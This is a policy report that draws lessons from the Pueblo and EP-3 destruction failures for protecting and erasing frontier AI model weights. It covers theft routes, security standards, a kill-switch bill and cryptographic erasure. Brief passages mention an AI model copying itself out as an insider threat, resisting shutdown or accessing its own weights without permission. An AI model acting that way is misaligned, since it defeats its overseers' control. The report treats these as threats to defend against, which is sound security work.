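Between 5 and 23 January the Pueblo received and kept a copy of the Navy's intelligence broadcast for the western Pacific. A joint team from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services analysed between 7,000 and 8,000 of the captured messages in *Damage Assessment of the Compromise of Operational Intelligence Broadcast Messages* (1969). According to the State Department's summary, the team found a major compromise of intelligence sources and methods in Southeast Asia.

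Little of this had anything to do with the ship's mission. NSA used about 3,500 of the messages just to assess the damage to its work against North Vietnam, where American aircrews relied on intercepted signals to warn them of fighters and missiles. Of the roughly 397 signals-intelligence documents aboard, about 55 dealt directly or indirectly with North Korea. The ship also carried some 90 documents from the Defense Intelligence Agency setting out what it wanted to know about the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, which showed a reader where American knowledge was limited.

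Issuing new keys could not help with any of this. A government that learns which of its signals an opponent can read may change them, forcing the opponent to start again. NSA feared that the captured papers could prompt such changes in several countries for the next ten years. It also complained that many of the reports described how the intelligence had been obtained when readers needed only the intelligence itself, so the captured pages revealed more than necessary.

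The captors seem to have valued the cipher material even more highly. They publicised other secret documents from the ship for propaganda, but never the machines or keys. NSA took this silence as a sign that the captors understood what they had and did not want the Americans to know how much had survived.

### The spy who had the keys

NSA was calm about the captured machines because it assumed the enemy didn't have the keys, but the enemy did. John Walker, a U.S. Navy radio specialist, had recently begun selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* (2016), a page on the captured equipment, dates the start of his spying to December 1967, the month before the Pueblo sailed for North Korea. Walker and several associates continued spying for 18 years before the FBI arrested him.

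The two losses were far more useful to the Soviet Union together than separately. Walker's keys were only settings, and using them required knowing exactly how the machine worked. The Pueblo's machines and manuals supplied that knowledge, but the ship's keys were no longer current once the Americans had replaced them. With both the Pueblo material and Walker's keys, a Soviet analyst could build or repair a machine, set it with the key for a given day and read whatever the Soviet Union had recorded that day.

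Tordella had described this possibility in July 1969, warning that detailed knowledge of American cipher practice would greatly help anyone who obtained keys by clandestine means. The thief would also need to identify the right circuit and have recordings with accurate times. NSA therefore understood the danger in principle, but it rated the threat without knowing that someone was already supplying the keys.

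There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union saw the equipment. Prados and Cheevers write that a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow a few days after the seizure with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which officials guessed might have come from the ship. In his book, Cheevers cites NSA sources for the claim that Soviet technicians examined material from the Pueblo immediately after its capture and took several electronic components home.

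It is harder to say how much the machines added. According to Crypto Museum, the captured equipment and stolen keys together let the Soviet Union read well over a million messages. It also notes that some sources maintain that Walker supplied only keys at least two months old, and that the Soviet Union had almost certainly already received intact KW-7s lost in Vietnam. The first objection reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because old keys can still decrypt old recordings. The second objection is stronger, but it applies to only one of the four types of machine.

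Some writers go further and suggest that the Soviet Union arranged the seizure to get machines to use with Walker's keys. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, has raised the idea. Cox finds it intriguing but thinks most of the credible evidence shows that the seizure surprised and displeased the Soviets. They could have benefited from the capture without having planned it.

Encrypted model weights could be stolen in the same way if an enemy captured the drives and a spy had already copied the key. An owner who erased the key without knowing about the copy would make NSA's mistake and believe that the captured drives were useless.

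### How much harm did it do?

In 1969, NSA's assessors wrote that the exposure of American interception work around the world was "without precedence in U.S. cryptologic history". General Carter, the agency's director, told the deputy defense secretary that the damage would probably reach the worst case NSA had predicted in May 1968. About two weeks later, he said it might be even greater.

In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Cheevers accepts that the capture was one of the worst intelligence debacles in American history, but argues that the country was lucky. NSA concluded in 1969 that North Vietnam had gained no apparent battlefield advantage. Cheevers adds that no evidence has since surfaced that the incident damaged American security.

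The two verdicts are partly about different things, since NSA was measuring what the North Koreans had obtained and Cheevers was asking what anyone did with it. An enormous loss can do little harm if the captor is slow to use the material or passes on only part of it. The finding on North Vietnam is evidence that the loss did little harm where American lives were most obviously at risk.

But Cheevers's wider claim is too strong. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, an account from the American military's media service, reports that North Korea changed its communications security after the capture, which intelligence officials expected to hamper interception. This harm is small compared with those NSA feared. Other such harms may have gone unproven because, as NSA pointed out, countries change their signals all the time for their own reasons, which makes it extremely difficult to trace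 any one change to the Pueblo. A lack of evidence of harm is therefore weaker evidence that there was none. The finding on North Vietnam also came only about a year after the capture, when NSA was expecting effects for up to ten years.

The claim is weakest when applied to the Soviet Union. Cheevers concludes in his own book that Moscow appeared to have benefited substantially, and the Walker spy ring gave it a way to do so that NSA's analysts did not know about in 1969.

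## Did emergency destruction work better after the Pueblo?

Emergency destruction worked better for cipher keys after the Pueblo, but hardly worked at all for anything else. In April 2001 a damaged American spy aircraft landed in China, and its crew faced the same task as the Pueblo's. They erased or threw out nearly all the keys aboard, but left behind most of the intelligence documents and the most sensitive software. Much of what went wrong was among the problems the United States had set out to fix in 1969.

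### The reforms of 1968 and 1969

The first change was to carry fewer documents. Immediately after the capture, NSA asked the Naval Security Group, which supplied the intelligence detachments, to remove NSA documents that a mission did not strictly need. The group did this on all the Technical Research Ships, a larger class of spy ship. In February 1969 NSA told the Defense Department that it was also reviewing the signals-intelligence documents on every ship and aircraft that carried them. That summer a group under the United States Intelligence Board recommended holding less material at exposed posts, ensuring that staff there had adequate procedures for destroying it, and training them to endure detention.

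In July 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird sent Congress a ten-point account of what had changed. According to *Spy Ships To Fight Back* (1969), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, spy ships now sailed with smaller crews and less classified material. They also had new scuttling devices and orders to resist search and seizure by every available means.

At a meeting held after North Korea shot down a Navy EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft in April 1969, NSA staff generally felt that a destruct system "is not the total answer", according to the agency's minutes, *Lessons Learned Pueblo and EC-121 Incidents*. They wanted each mission's tasks to determine what technical material went aboard.

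These reforms were sensible and addressed the main causes of the loss. But unlike installing a scuttling device, which is done once, keeping a ship's load of documents small requires a check before every mission. Cox, writing as the Navy's director of history, remarks that many of the Pueblo's lessons about emergency destruction had to be relearned at Hainan in 2001.

### The aircraft that landed on Hainan

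The aircraft was an EP-3E, a four-engine Navy plane with 24 people aboard. It was monitoring Chinese military signals from international airspace. The fullest account of its loss is the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a classified review finished in July 2001. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took a copy, and The Intercept made it public with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

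At 9:05 a.m. Chinese time, a Chinese fighter making its third close approach hit one of the EP-3's propellers and broke in half. The EP-3 rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, fully regained control. He landed at Lingshui, a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, at 9:34. The Intercept gives about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, but the review's times give 29. Chinese soldiers surrounded the plane and watched the crew, who had another 26 minutes aboard before leaving at about 10:00.

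The crew began destroying material several minutes after the collision, because at first everyone was preparing to bail out. The table shows what they did with the main kinds of material, as the U.S. Navy and NSA reconstructed it.

| Material | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keys stored in the 16 cipher machines left aboard | Erased them electronically | Nobody could recover them |
| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95 per cent and tore up the rest by hand | China kept some of the torn pieces |
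| Installed receivers and signal processors | Erased memories, smashed screens and controls | Critical hardware survived |
| Three laptops for radar intelligence | Hit them with an axe and threw out two | China got the third, with its data |
| Three computers for communications intelligence | Threw one on the floor, hit one with an axe, stowed one undamaged | China got all the data on two and perhaps some on the third |

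The electronic erasure, or zeroisation, took little effort. Each machine overwrote its 128-bit key several times, and the reviewers rated this 100 per cent effective. The Pueblo's crew had needed 15 to 20 minutes to break up a single cipher machine.

Smashing equipment worked no better than it had in 1968. The only axe was a dull hatchet, about 16 inches long, meant for escaping the aircraft. The crew attacked the screens and controls in front of them, but the more important tuners and processors were out of reach in rugged cases. Someone took the metal box of keying material from the navigator and used it as a hammer. It sprang open and scattered its contents, and the crew lost time picking them up before they could throw the box out.

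The reviewers later had the same kinds of computer dropped, struck and stamped on at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center. None of the three suffered enough damage to rule out recovering its data. Two of the computers that China returned had shattered hard drives, but one of them had been stowed undamaged, and the tests on the other model had not harmed its drive. The reviewers concluded that China had copied the drives and then broken them, so the shattered drives were no evidence that the data was safe.

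### Why there was time but not enough destruction

The reviewers found that the EP-3's crew had enough time to throw out all the sensitive material, even though the emergency left them less than half an hour in the air. The Pueblo's crew had about two and a half hours between first contact and boarding. The EP-3's crew had an easier task because they carried much less material and were flying over open sea, where a laptop thrown from a hatch needs no further destruction if nobody can find it.

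Jettisoning equipment at sea, which has no equivalent for the owner of a data centre, is safer in some circumstances than in others. NSA's lectures on communications security describe growing doubts about the practice as submersibles reached greater depths, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2015), *NSA Lectures on Communications Security from 1973*. The EP-3 reviewers nonetheless thought it very unlikely that China would recover anything, because the objects were small and had fallen over a wide area.

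Much of the material stayed aboard because of a misunderstanding. Osborn first ordered the crew to prepare to ditch and to start destruction. Under the squadron's plan, a crew ditching in more than 6,000 feet of water should let the classified material sink with the aircraft. The officer in charge of communications intelligence expected a ditching, so the material in that section went into satchels and then into a cabinet. Osborn then decided to land. He told one senior officer face to face, but that officer did not tell the rest of the crew, and the noise from the damaged fuselage made it hard to hear through a helmet. Some people realised they were landing only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

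Several crew members had thought the satchels should be thrown out of the hatch, but none insisted. After they landed, nobody told Osborn how much remained, and he left the aircraft believing it held only scraps of paper and wrecked equipment. Bucher had been similarly misinformed on the bridge of the Pueblo. In both cases, nobody was assigned to check what was left and report it to the commander.

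Emergency destruction also nearly cut the crew off from headquarters. They cut the power to a satellite radio, which wiped its stored frequencies. After landing, an officer remembered the right frequency and got the radio working again. This worked only because nobody had yet erased the key in its encryption device. The crew reported their landing and then erased the key. The reviewers recommended that future plans list the equipment to keep until last.

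### A crew that had practised everything else

Only one of the 24 people aboard had taken part in a destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had covered the procedures in training without practising them, and eight had no training in them. The squadron required a drill on every deployment but had not held one on this deployment. Nobody opened the emergency plan, which was on the aircraft and included a checklist for each position.

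One crew member told The Intercept, "We trained parachute drills about a million times." Consistent with that training, the crew prepared to bail out largely as they should have, but in the same shock and noise they improvised the destruction badly. The comparison is imperfect because putting on a parachute is simpler than deciding which of several hundred items to destroy first. Still, the difference makes it hard to blame the outcome on panic alone, and the reviewers named poor training as the primary cause of the loss.

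A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance, according to CBS News, whereas the joint review found their safeguarding of classified material poor. Both recommended regular destruction drills.

Like the Pueblo, the aircraft was also carrying far too much classified material. It held nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that would not be used until well after the flight, as well as study notes on Russia, India and the Persian Gulf. Some computers held files that neither the crew nor the ground staff knew about. The inventory left in Okinawa was so incomplete that investigators discovered some of the classified material only when they got the aircraft back. The 1969 review of what ships and aircraft carried had evidently not become a lasting practice, and reviewers of the incident blamed "systemic complacency" in the organisations that prepared the flights.

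Some critics thought Osborn should have ditched the plane to destroy everything at once. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, said so in 2014, though he later told The Intercept that he hesitated to second-guess a pilot on the scene. Osborn answered that ditching would have killed everyone aboard. The squadron's plan explicitly put the crew's safety ahead of destruction, and the reviewers praised the landing for saving 24 lives and an $80 million aircraft.

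### How much the loss mattered

The reviewers graded damage by how hard it would be to recover from. "Low" meant that normal work would repair it, "medium" meant that repairing it would take a concerted effort, and "high" meant that it could not be repaired. They rated the damage low for American ciphers, medium for tactical signals intelligence against China, and low for signals intelligence against China as a whole.

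The keys come closest to a documented success in either case. The crew got rid of most of them, and within 15 hours of the landing the controlling authorities had replaced every communications key aboard. Another key, which authenticated Global Positioning System signals, had 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace. The reviewers noticed no interference with the system during that time. China might still have been able to read some Pacific messages from 31 March and 1 April, if it had recorded them and could piece together the torn keys. There were few messages because it was a weekend, and those at risk were short-lived tactical reports.

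This success owed as much to the people who replaced the keys as to the crew. Luck also helped. Versions of all the cipher machines left aboard had already fallen into other hands, and Osborn told The Intercept that the aircraft's ageing surveillance equipment was due to be upgraded two weeks later. The same performance on a newly equipped aircraft could have exposed considerably more.

Successful emergency destruction is probably more common than the published record suggests. A crew that destroys everything leaves little for a damage assessment to describe, and the owner of the material has no reason to publicize a near loss. The Pueblo and the EP-3 show how emergency destruction fails, but they can't be used to estimate its failure rate.

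Nobody could replace the signals-intelligence software as they had the keys. Cipher designers still planned for capture, as they had in 1968, but the reviewers found that those responsible for signals intelligence assumed someone would always protect or destroy their material in time. They had no other protection when that failed. On the reviewers' scale, losing usable model weights to capture would count as high damage.

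### Shredded paper in Tehran

Emergency destruction failed in another way when Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The staff had shredders, which were better for destroying paper than anything on the Pueblo's deck. But the shredders cut documents into strips, and the Iranians pieced many of the documents back together and published them. Rijmenants (2009) notes in a blog post that NSA's lectures use both the embassy and the Pueblo as examples of how destruction can go wrong.

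The staff had to work in a hurry, while their captors could take their time. A method that would defeat a thief with an hour may fail against a government with years and plenty of labour. American experts confirmed this after Hainan, when they reconstructed key tape from pieces torn the way the EP-3's crew had torn theirs. The reviewers recommended crosscut shredders, which cut paper in two directions, leaving much smaller pieces.

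### What equipment could fix

By 2001, better equipment let a crew with almost no training in emergency destruction erase the keys in every cipher machine they left behind, even on a barely controllable aircraft. It could also have replaced the paper keys they carried. The squadron owned electronic devices that could hold all the keys and erase them quickly, but left those devices at the base and sent paper keys on the flight.

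The equipment of the time was inadequate for destroying data on computers. The Air Force's RC-135 spy planes had a command that overwrote every disk in its drive, but it took about three hours, roughly six times as long as the EP-3 stayed in the air after the collision. The Air Force hoped to get this below 30 minutes, which would still have been slightly too slow. The U.S. Navy and NSA reviewers saw more promise in encrypting the data, so that a captured laptop would be useless. They also proposed very cheap changes, such as marking computers to show where to strike the hard drive, and replacing a lock with a quick-release bolt so the crew could pull out the drive.

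No device could have alerted the crew that they were about to land, or shown Osborn that the satchels were still in the cabinet. Preventing those failures required drills, an accurate inventory and one person in charge of all the destruction. Next month's keys could have stayed in Okinawa, which needed only a decision before take-off.

Other American units had already made it less disruptive to start early by dividing emergency destruction into phases, three on Navy surface ships and two on RC-135s. An RC-135 crew first destroyed backup disks, technical manuals and recorded tapes, which it could lose without ending the mission, and left the working disks and cipher machines until the danger was clearer. But even the RC-135 crews only talked through the procedure before each mission and did not practise it on the ground or in the air.

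## Who could capture frontier weights, and what do present plans provide?

The crews of the Pueblo and the EP-3 could see the people about to take their secrets. The owner of a frontier model would get the same warning if soldiers stormed a data centre. But an insider or a hacker can take weights without anyone noticing, so emergency destruction does little against either. Published plans for protecting weights mostly concern stealthy theft. The most detailed, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a draft that mentions erasure only as something a chip might do when someone tampers with it. An American bill from July 2026 would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but also to preserve the weights after a government order.

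### Five routes of loss

| Route | Would the owner notice in time? | Could destruction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed seizure of a data centre | Almost certainly | Yes, if it finishes before the attackers reach the machines |
| Confiscation by a host government | Usually | Yes, but it may be illegal, and local staff may refuse |
| Theft of hardware, on site or in transit | Probably, though perhaps only once it has gone | Only if the hardware can erase itself, or its contents are encrypted and the owner can destroy the key |
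| Copying by an insider | Often not | No, because the copy is already elsewhere |
| Remote intrusion | Often not | No more than cutting the connection would |

Two recent events, a bombardment and a delivery, provide some evidence about the first and third routes, although neither was an attempt to steal weights.

### Armed seizure

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports Amazon's account that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* adds that Amazon lost two of the three zones in its Emirates region. Amazon keeps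 these zones separate so that one can fail without the others. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that banking and payment services failed as a result.

The strikes show some of the conditions in which a destruction system would have to work, although the attackers damaged these sites from a distance and did not seize them. A system that ran on mains power would have failed at the moment of the attack, and one triggered automatically by a violent shock or a loss of power might have erased everything in the building when nobody was trying to capture it.

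A strike is also a poor way to destroy weights. A drive keeps its contents without power, and the Army's tests after the EP-3 incident suggest that it might still be readable after a ceiling collapsed on it. The strike might also leave the data centre with broken doors, no working alarms and no staff inside, so a raid soon afterwards would be easier than a raid on an intact building.

Losing two zones at once may also encourage cloud customers to spread their services over more regions. This would make the services more reliable, but it would also put copies of a model's weights in more buildings, and someone would have to be able to destroy the copies in each building in an emergency.

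A foreign army is unlikely to seize a data centre in the United States outside a major war. The risk is greater for sites within reach of a hostile state, such as those in the Gulf. Of the five routes, military seizure is the most like the capture of the Pueblo. It is also the one where destruction could help most, because the attack is obvious and the attackers need time to get in.

### Confiscation by a host government

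A government that wanted weights stored on its territory could send officials with a court order or an emergency decree instead of using force, and the guards might well have to let them in.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) accepts that some frontier infrastructure will be abroad, and asks which assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions and on what conditions. It argues that these questions should be settled before today's investments become too costly to reverse. Weights are the obvious asset to consider separately, since a developer could use foreign data centres for less sensitive work and keep its best model at home.

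The owner would probably notice a confiscation, and might see relations with the host government deteriorate for months beforehand, but acting on that warning would be difficult. Once officials have served an order, destroying anything it covers could be a crime. The local employees with access to the machines would be the ones to face prosecution, so few companies could count on them to destroy the weights.

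The owner's choice is much easier before any order arrives, while deleting a copy of the weights is still an ordinary business decision. Similarly, the Pueblo's crew could have put the ship's surplus papers ashore in Japan without having to judge North Korea's intentions. A developer could decide in advance which political events would lead it to withdraw its weights from a country, and keep serving customers there from elsewhere.

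### Theft of hardware

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this account from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The weights were for the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

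A robbery on the road would have been obvious at once. Destroying the travelling copy would also have been an easy decision, because OpenAI still had the original and could have made a second trip. If the drives were encrypted and the key travelled separately, nobody would have needed to destroy anything.

Now that the weights are installed, any emergency destruction would depend on the laboratory's plans and guards, because the laboratory owns the machine and OpenAI presumably can't send an erase command to a classified network. A developer that delivers weights to a customer's site hands over responsibility for destroying them, so it would be sensible for the contract to state who must do so and when.

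Deliveries like this could become common. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the machines that hold a protected model would sit in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave over a network, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This would close off much of the network route for theft, but more drives would have to be transported.

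Thieves could also take drives from inside a data centre. The owner may notice this later than a robbery, because drives fail regularly in any large installation and a missing one can look like another failure until someone checks the rack. A technician who removes a supposedly broken drive for disposal may attract no attention.

### Insiders and remote intruders

Against insiders, Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on vetting and on making people work in pairs. They sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. They admit in the draft that a private company's background checks may not be good enough against a determined state, and that developers may need the government's help.

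The draft would also require two authorised people, at least one of them a top-level custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. This is a good defence against one disloyal employee, but it could slow the response to an emergency. If erasing the weights counted as a sensitive operation, two people would have to be reachable during an assault. On the Pueblo, the custodian of the safe took about ten minutes to reach it. The American government's catalogue of security controls includes a general caution to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety demands an immediate response. The draft repeats this caution but does not apply it to destroying weights.

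The paper also counts the model itself as a possible insider, since an AI system might try to copy itself out, but it leaves specific measures against this threat to a later version. Destruction has the same limits against such a system as against a human thief.

A remote intruder doesn't need to enter the building and has good reason to stay unnoticed. The owner's best chance of a timely warning may be that another company detects the same attackers first. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Department of Homeland Security bring AI data centres under its planned rule on reporting cyber incidents, or set up a voluntary scheme for sharing intelligence with the companies.

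### RAND's five levels

In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable states.
- SL5: the same states' top-priority operations.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal of SL5 is only a system that could plausibly stop such an operation. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the RAND study, RAND recommends SL4 and SL5 for models that have dangerous capabilities and whose theft would pose a serious risk.

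When the draft came out in March 2026, no developer could have met its requirements for SL5, because commercial AI accelerators lacked some of the security features it calls for. The chips' makers also did not claim to protect against physical attack. The draft does not grade individual companies on the lower levels. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group whose members wrote the draft, wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so.

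That timetable may be too slow for the models that most need protecting. The task force's main example is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, and its report cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both the timetable and OpenAI's forecast are right, such a lab could have the model before it can secure the weights.

### What the SL5 draft says about capture

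The draft includes strong physical defences. Protected rooms would have no gaps in their walls, floors or ceilings, and no windows wherever possible. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one authorised person at a time. Sensors would cover every entrance and detect movement inside.

The draft adopts the government rules for classified rooms, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Weights on running servers would presumably fall under the 5-minute rule. Someone already in the room could pull out a drive in seconds, but a 5-minute response may still be fast enough against burglars, because the guards can catch them on the way out. Against an armed force that can defeat the guards, the response time matters only as a measure of how long the staff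 would be on their own.

The draft mentions emergency destruction only in a passage on tampering. AI accelerators have to decrypt weights to compute with them, so the draft requires protection against physical attack wherever unencrypted data exists in the chip. The device must detect tampering, and its response "may include zeroization of sensitive data". A lab could therefore meet this requirement with chips that do not erase their secrets.

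The draft contains no instructions for staff if attackers overrun the site, including who may order the weights destroyed, which copies to destroy first or how long destruction may take. This omission is weaker evidence of a gap in planning than it seems, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing government standards. A lab that followed all those standards might well end up with an emergency plan.

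Even so, erasure probably belonged in this first version. The authors explain that security features have to go into a chip before its design is final, so labs must approach manufacturers years ahead. An accelerator's ability to erase its own memory and keys is such a feature. If a later version requires erasure, labs may already have bought a generation of chips that can't do it.

The draft also sets three aims for the protected assets: keeping them secret, unaltered and available. Emergency destruction gives up availability to preserve secrecy. The draft does not rank these aims, so it gives a site manager little help in deciding whether to destroy the assets.

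Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside a single tamper-resistant casing, and it would accept only a small set of commands from outside software. A captor would have a sealed box instead of a rack of ordinary drives. But the module is still a research proposal, ranked eighth in importance on their agenda, and nobody should count on it for a data centre being built now.

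### RAND's design for a secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes buildings that would meet SL5 by doing much less than an ordinary data centre. They would run finished models but not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would keep the most critical components simple enough to prove mathematically that they behave as specified.

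RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. The task force is still waiting for suitable chips, but it is planning for a whole research operation, with training, experiments and several linked sites. RAND accepts fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who may enter, and concedes that these restrictions make the design unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A popular chatbot would have to run elsewhere, so the design could protect some copies of a model while others stayed in ordinary data centres.

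The protections in RAND's summary all serve to keep attackers out, or to keep the weights and other data in and unaltered. Some would also make emergency destruction easier. With fixed software and no training, the site would hold no late checkpoints or experimental versions, and staff could know exactly where every copy was. But with so few connections, an owner might find it hard to send an erase command from outside, and the decision would then be left to whoever was in the building or to an automatic device.

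### Stopping a model leaves its weights in place

The emergency power that American lawmakers have discussed is the power to switch a model off. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems.

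Shutting down a model does not erase it. When a company stops a model, the accelerators can free the memory that held the weights, but the weights file stays on the storage servers. Staff can load the file and run the model again. So can anyone who captures the servers, if the file is unencrypted or they also have the key. The drone strikes in the Gulf caused shutdowns of this kind, taking machines offline without wiping their drives.

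The bill would forbid erasure in some circumstances. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and the company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, with no exception for a site under attack. The bill does not explain why, but investigators would want the model that caused the incident, and the bill also requires the government to verify compliance, by forensic review if necessary. A company that violated these provisions could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

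The two duties would seldom conflict, because the incidents that trigger an order concern a model's own behaviour. These include resisting shutdown, gaining access to its own weights without permission, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Theft or seizure by people does not trigger an order. A court or agency might still read the preservation rule strictly, and a brief exception for imminent capture would remove the doubt.

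The bill could still help with emergency destruction indirectly. To stop a model everywhere on command, a company has to know where every copy is running and have a reliable way to reach it, and it would need both to erase the copies.

### The incentives then and now

The Navy saved money by refusing the Pueblo a destruction system before it sailed. When North Korea captured the ship, NSA and others suffered much of the damage. AI developers have a stronger reason than the Navy had to protect their secrets, because model weights are their own most valuable product.

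Many security researchers still think developers and governments spend too little on security. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require much more investment than developers were then on course to make. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The New America think tank's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no separate effort to set security requirements for AI data centres, which officials mostly treated like other data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) objects to this approach because AI data centres concentrate so much value in one place.

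In July 2026 NIST released a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) was still recommending that year that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no such guidelines were in place.

Anthropic has published a design with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, for what it calls confidential inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data. Anthropic describes the design as part of a wider effort to protect its weights from increasingly capable attackers. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, both more senior than any ally Bucher had, contributed to the SL5 draft, though the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. A developer may also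 have an erasure plan that it keeps secret, since publishing the details would help an attacker defeat it.

These efforts mostly aim to prevent theft, and a company has weaker reasons to prepare to destroy its weights. The company would bear the whole loss if the destruction system went off by mistake, while much of the harm from a captured dangerous model would fall on the public. A company may also reasonably expect its government to deal with a foreign army. The Navy made a similar assumption when it relied on international law and custom to protect the Pueblo.

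The Navy's confidence rested on a long peacetime record, and data-centre owners had a similar record until the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Developers can no longer argue that states leave data centres alone, although a drone strike is very different from a seizure and does not imply that one is coming.

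The closest parallel between the Pueblo and an AI developer is the timing of the decision. The Navy could have installed a destruction system during the ship's refit, but by the time the Pueblo reached Japan, Bucher could choose only between thermite and hand tools. A developer that wants self-erasing accelerators has to ask the manufacturer for them during the design stage, several years before the developer is likely to feel threatened.

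## How can stored weights be made unreadable within seconds?

Cryptographic erasure, which means erasing the key to an encrypted file, can make stored weights unreadable within seconds. It works only on weights in storage, so the unencrypted copy that a running model needs in working memory requires other protection.

### Erasing a key instead of a file

Cryptographic erasure usually relies on two layers of keys.

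1. Before the weights reach a drive, software generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and encrypts the file with it.
2. A hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them, encrypts the data key with a master key that it keeps inside. The server stores the encrypted data key next to the file and discards the original.
3. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it and sends it back. The server then uses it to read the file.
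4. In an emergency, the module erases the master key. Nobody can then decrypt the data key, so nobody can read the file.

The drives hold the weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a master key. A captor who has the drives still can't decrypt the weights without the master key.

One master key can cover every checkpoint and fine-tuned version in the building, so erasing it takes no longer for a thousand files than for one. Overwriting takes longer with each copy. At 2 gigabytes a second, the 2-terabyte example model takes

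2,000 gigabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

A server that overwrote five copies in turn would need about 83 minutes. The master key is 32 bytes long.

Overwriting is also less thorough on solid-state drives. These drives have spare memory cells and move data around to spread the wear, so a user's commands can't reach every cell that has held data. In a draft of the guidelines discussed below, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of cells, of which the user can address only 900.

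Erasing the master key does not affect data keys that servers fetched earlier and still hold in memory. An emergency procedure therefore has to clear those keys too, or shut down the servers that hold them.

An owner can also use several master keys and erase them in stages. Staff could erase the key for old checkpoints at the first sign of trouble and keep the key for the model in service until the danger was clearer. RC-135 crews divided their destruction into similar stages.

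### When does this count as destruction?

The usual American reference for erasing storage is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, whose current revision appeared in September 2025. The July draft of that revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), distinguishes three grades of erasure. Clearing prevents data recovery through the drive's ordinary interface. Purging prevents recovery even with the best laboratory techniques, and destroying also leaves the drive unusable. Cryptographic erasure can count as purging and, according to the draft, typically takes a fraction of a second, but it is valid only under certain conditions.

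The draft rules out cryptographic erasure if someone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption, unless they sanitised the drive in between. A lab that saved unencrypted checkpoints in January and began encrypting in March could still have fragments of the January files in the drive's spare cells. The draft also rules out the method if nobody knows whether the drive held unencrypted sensitive data, so the owner needs records from the drive's first day in use.

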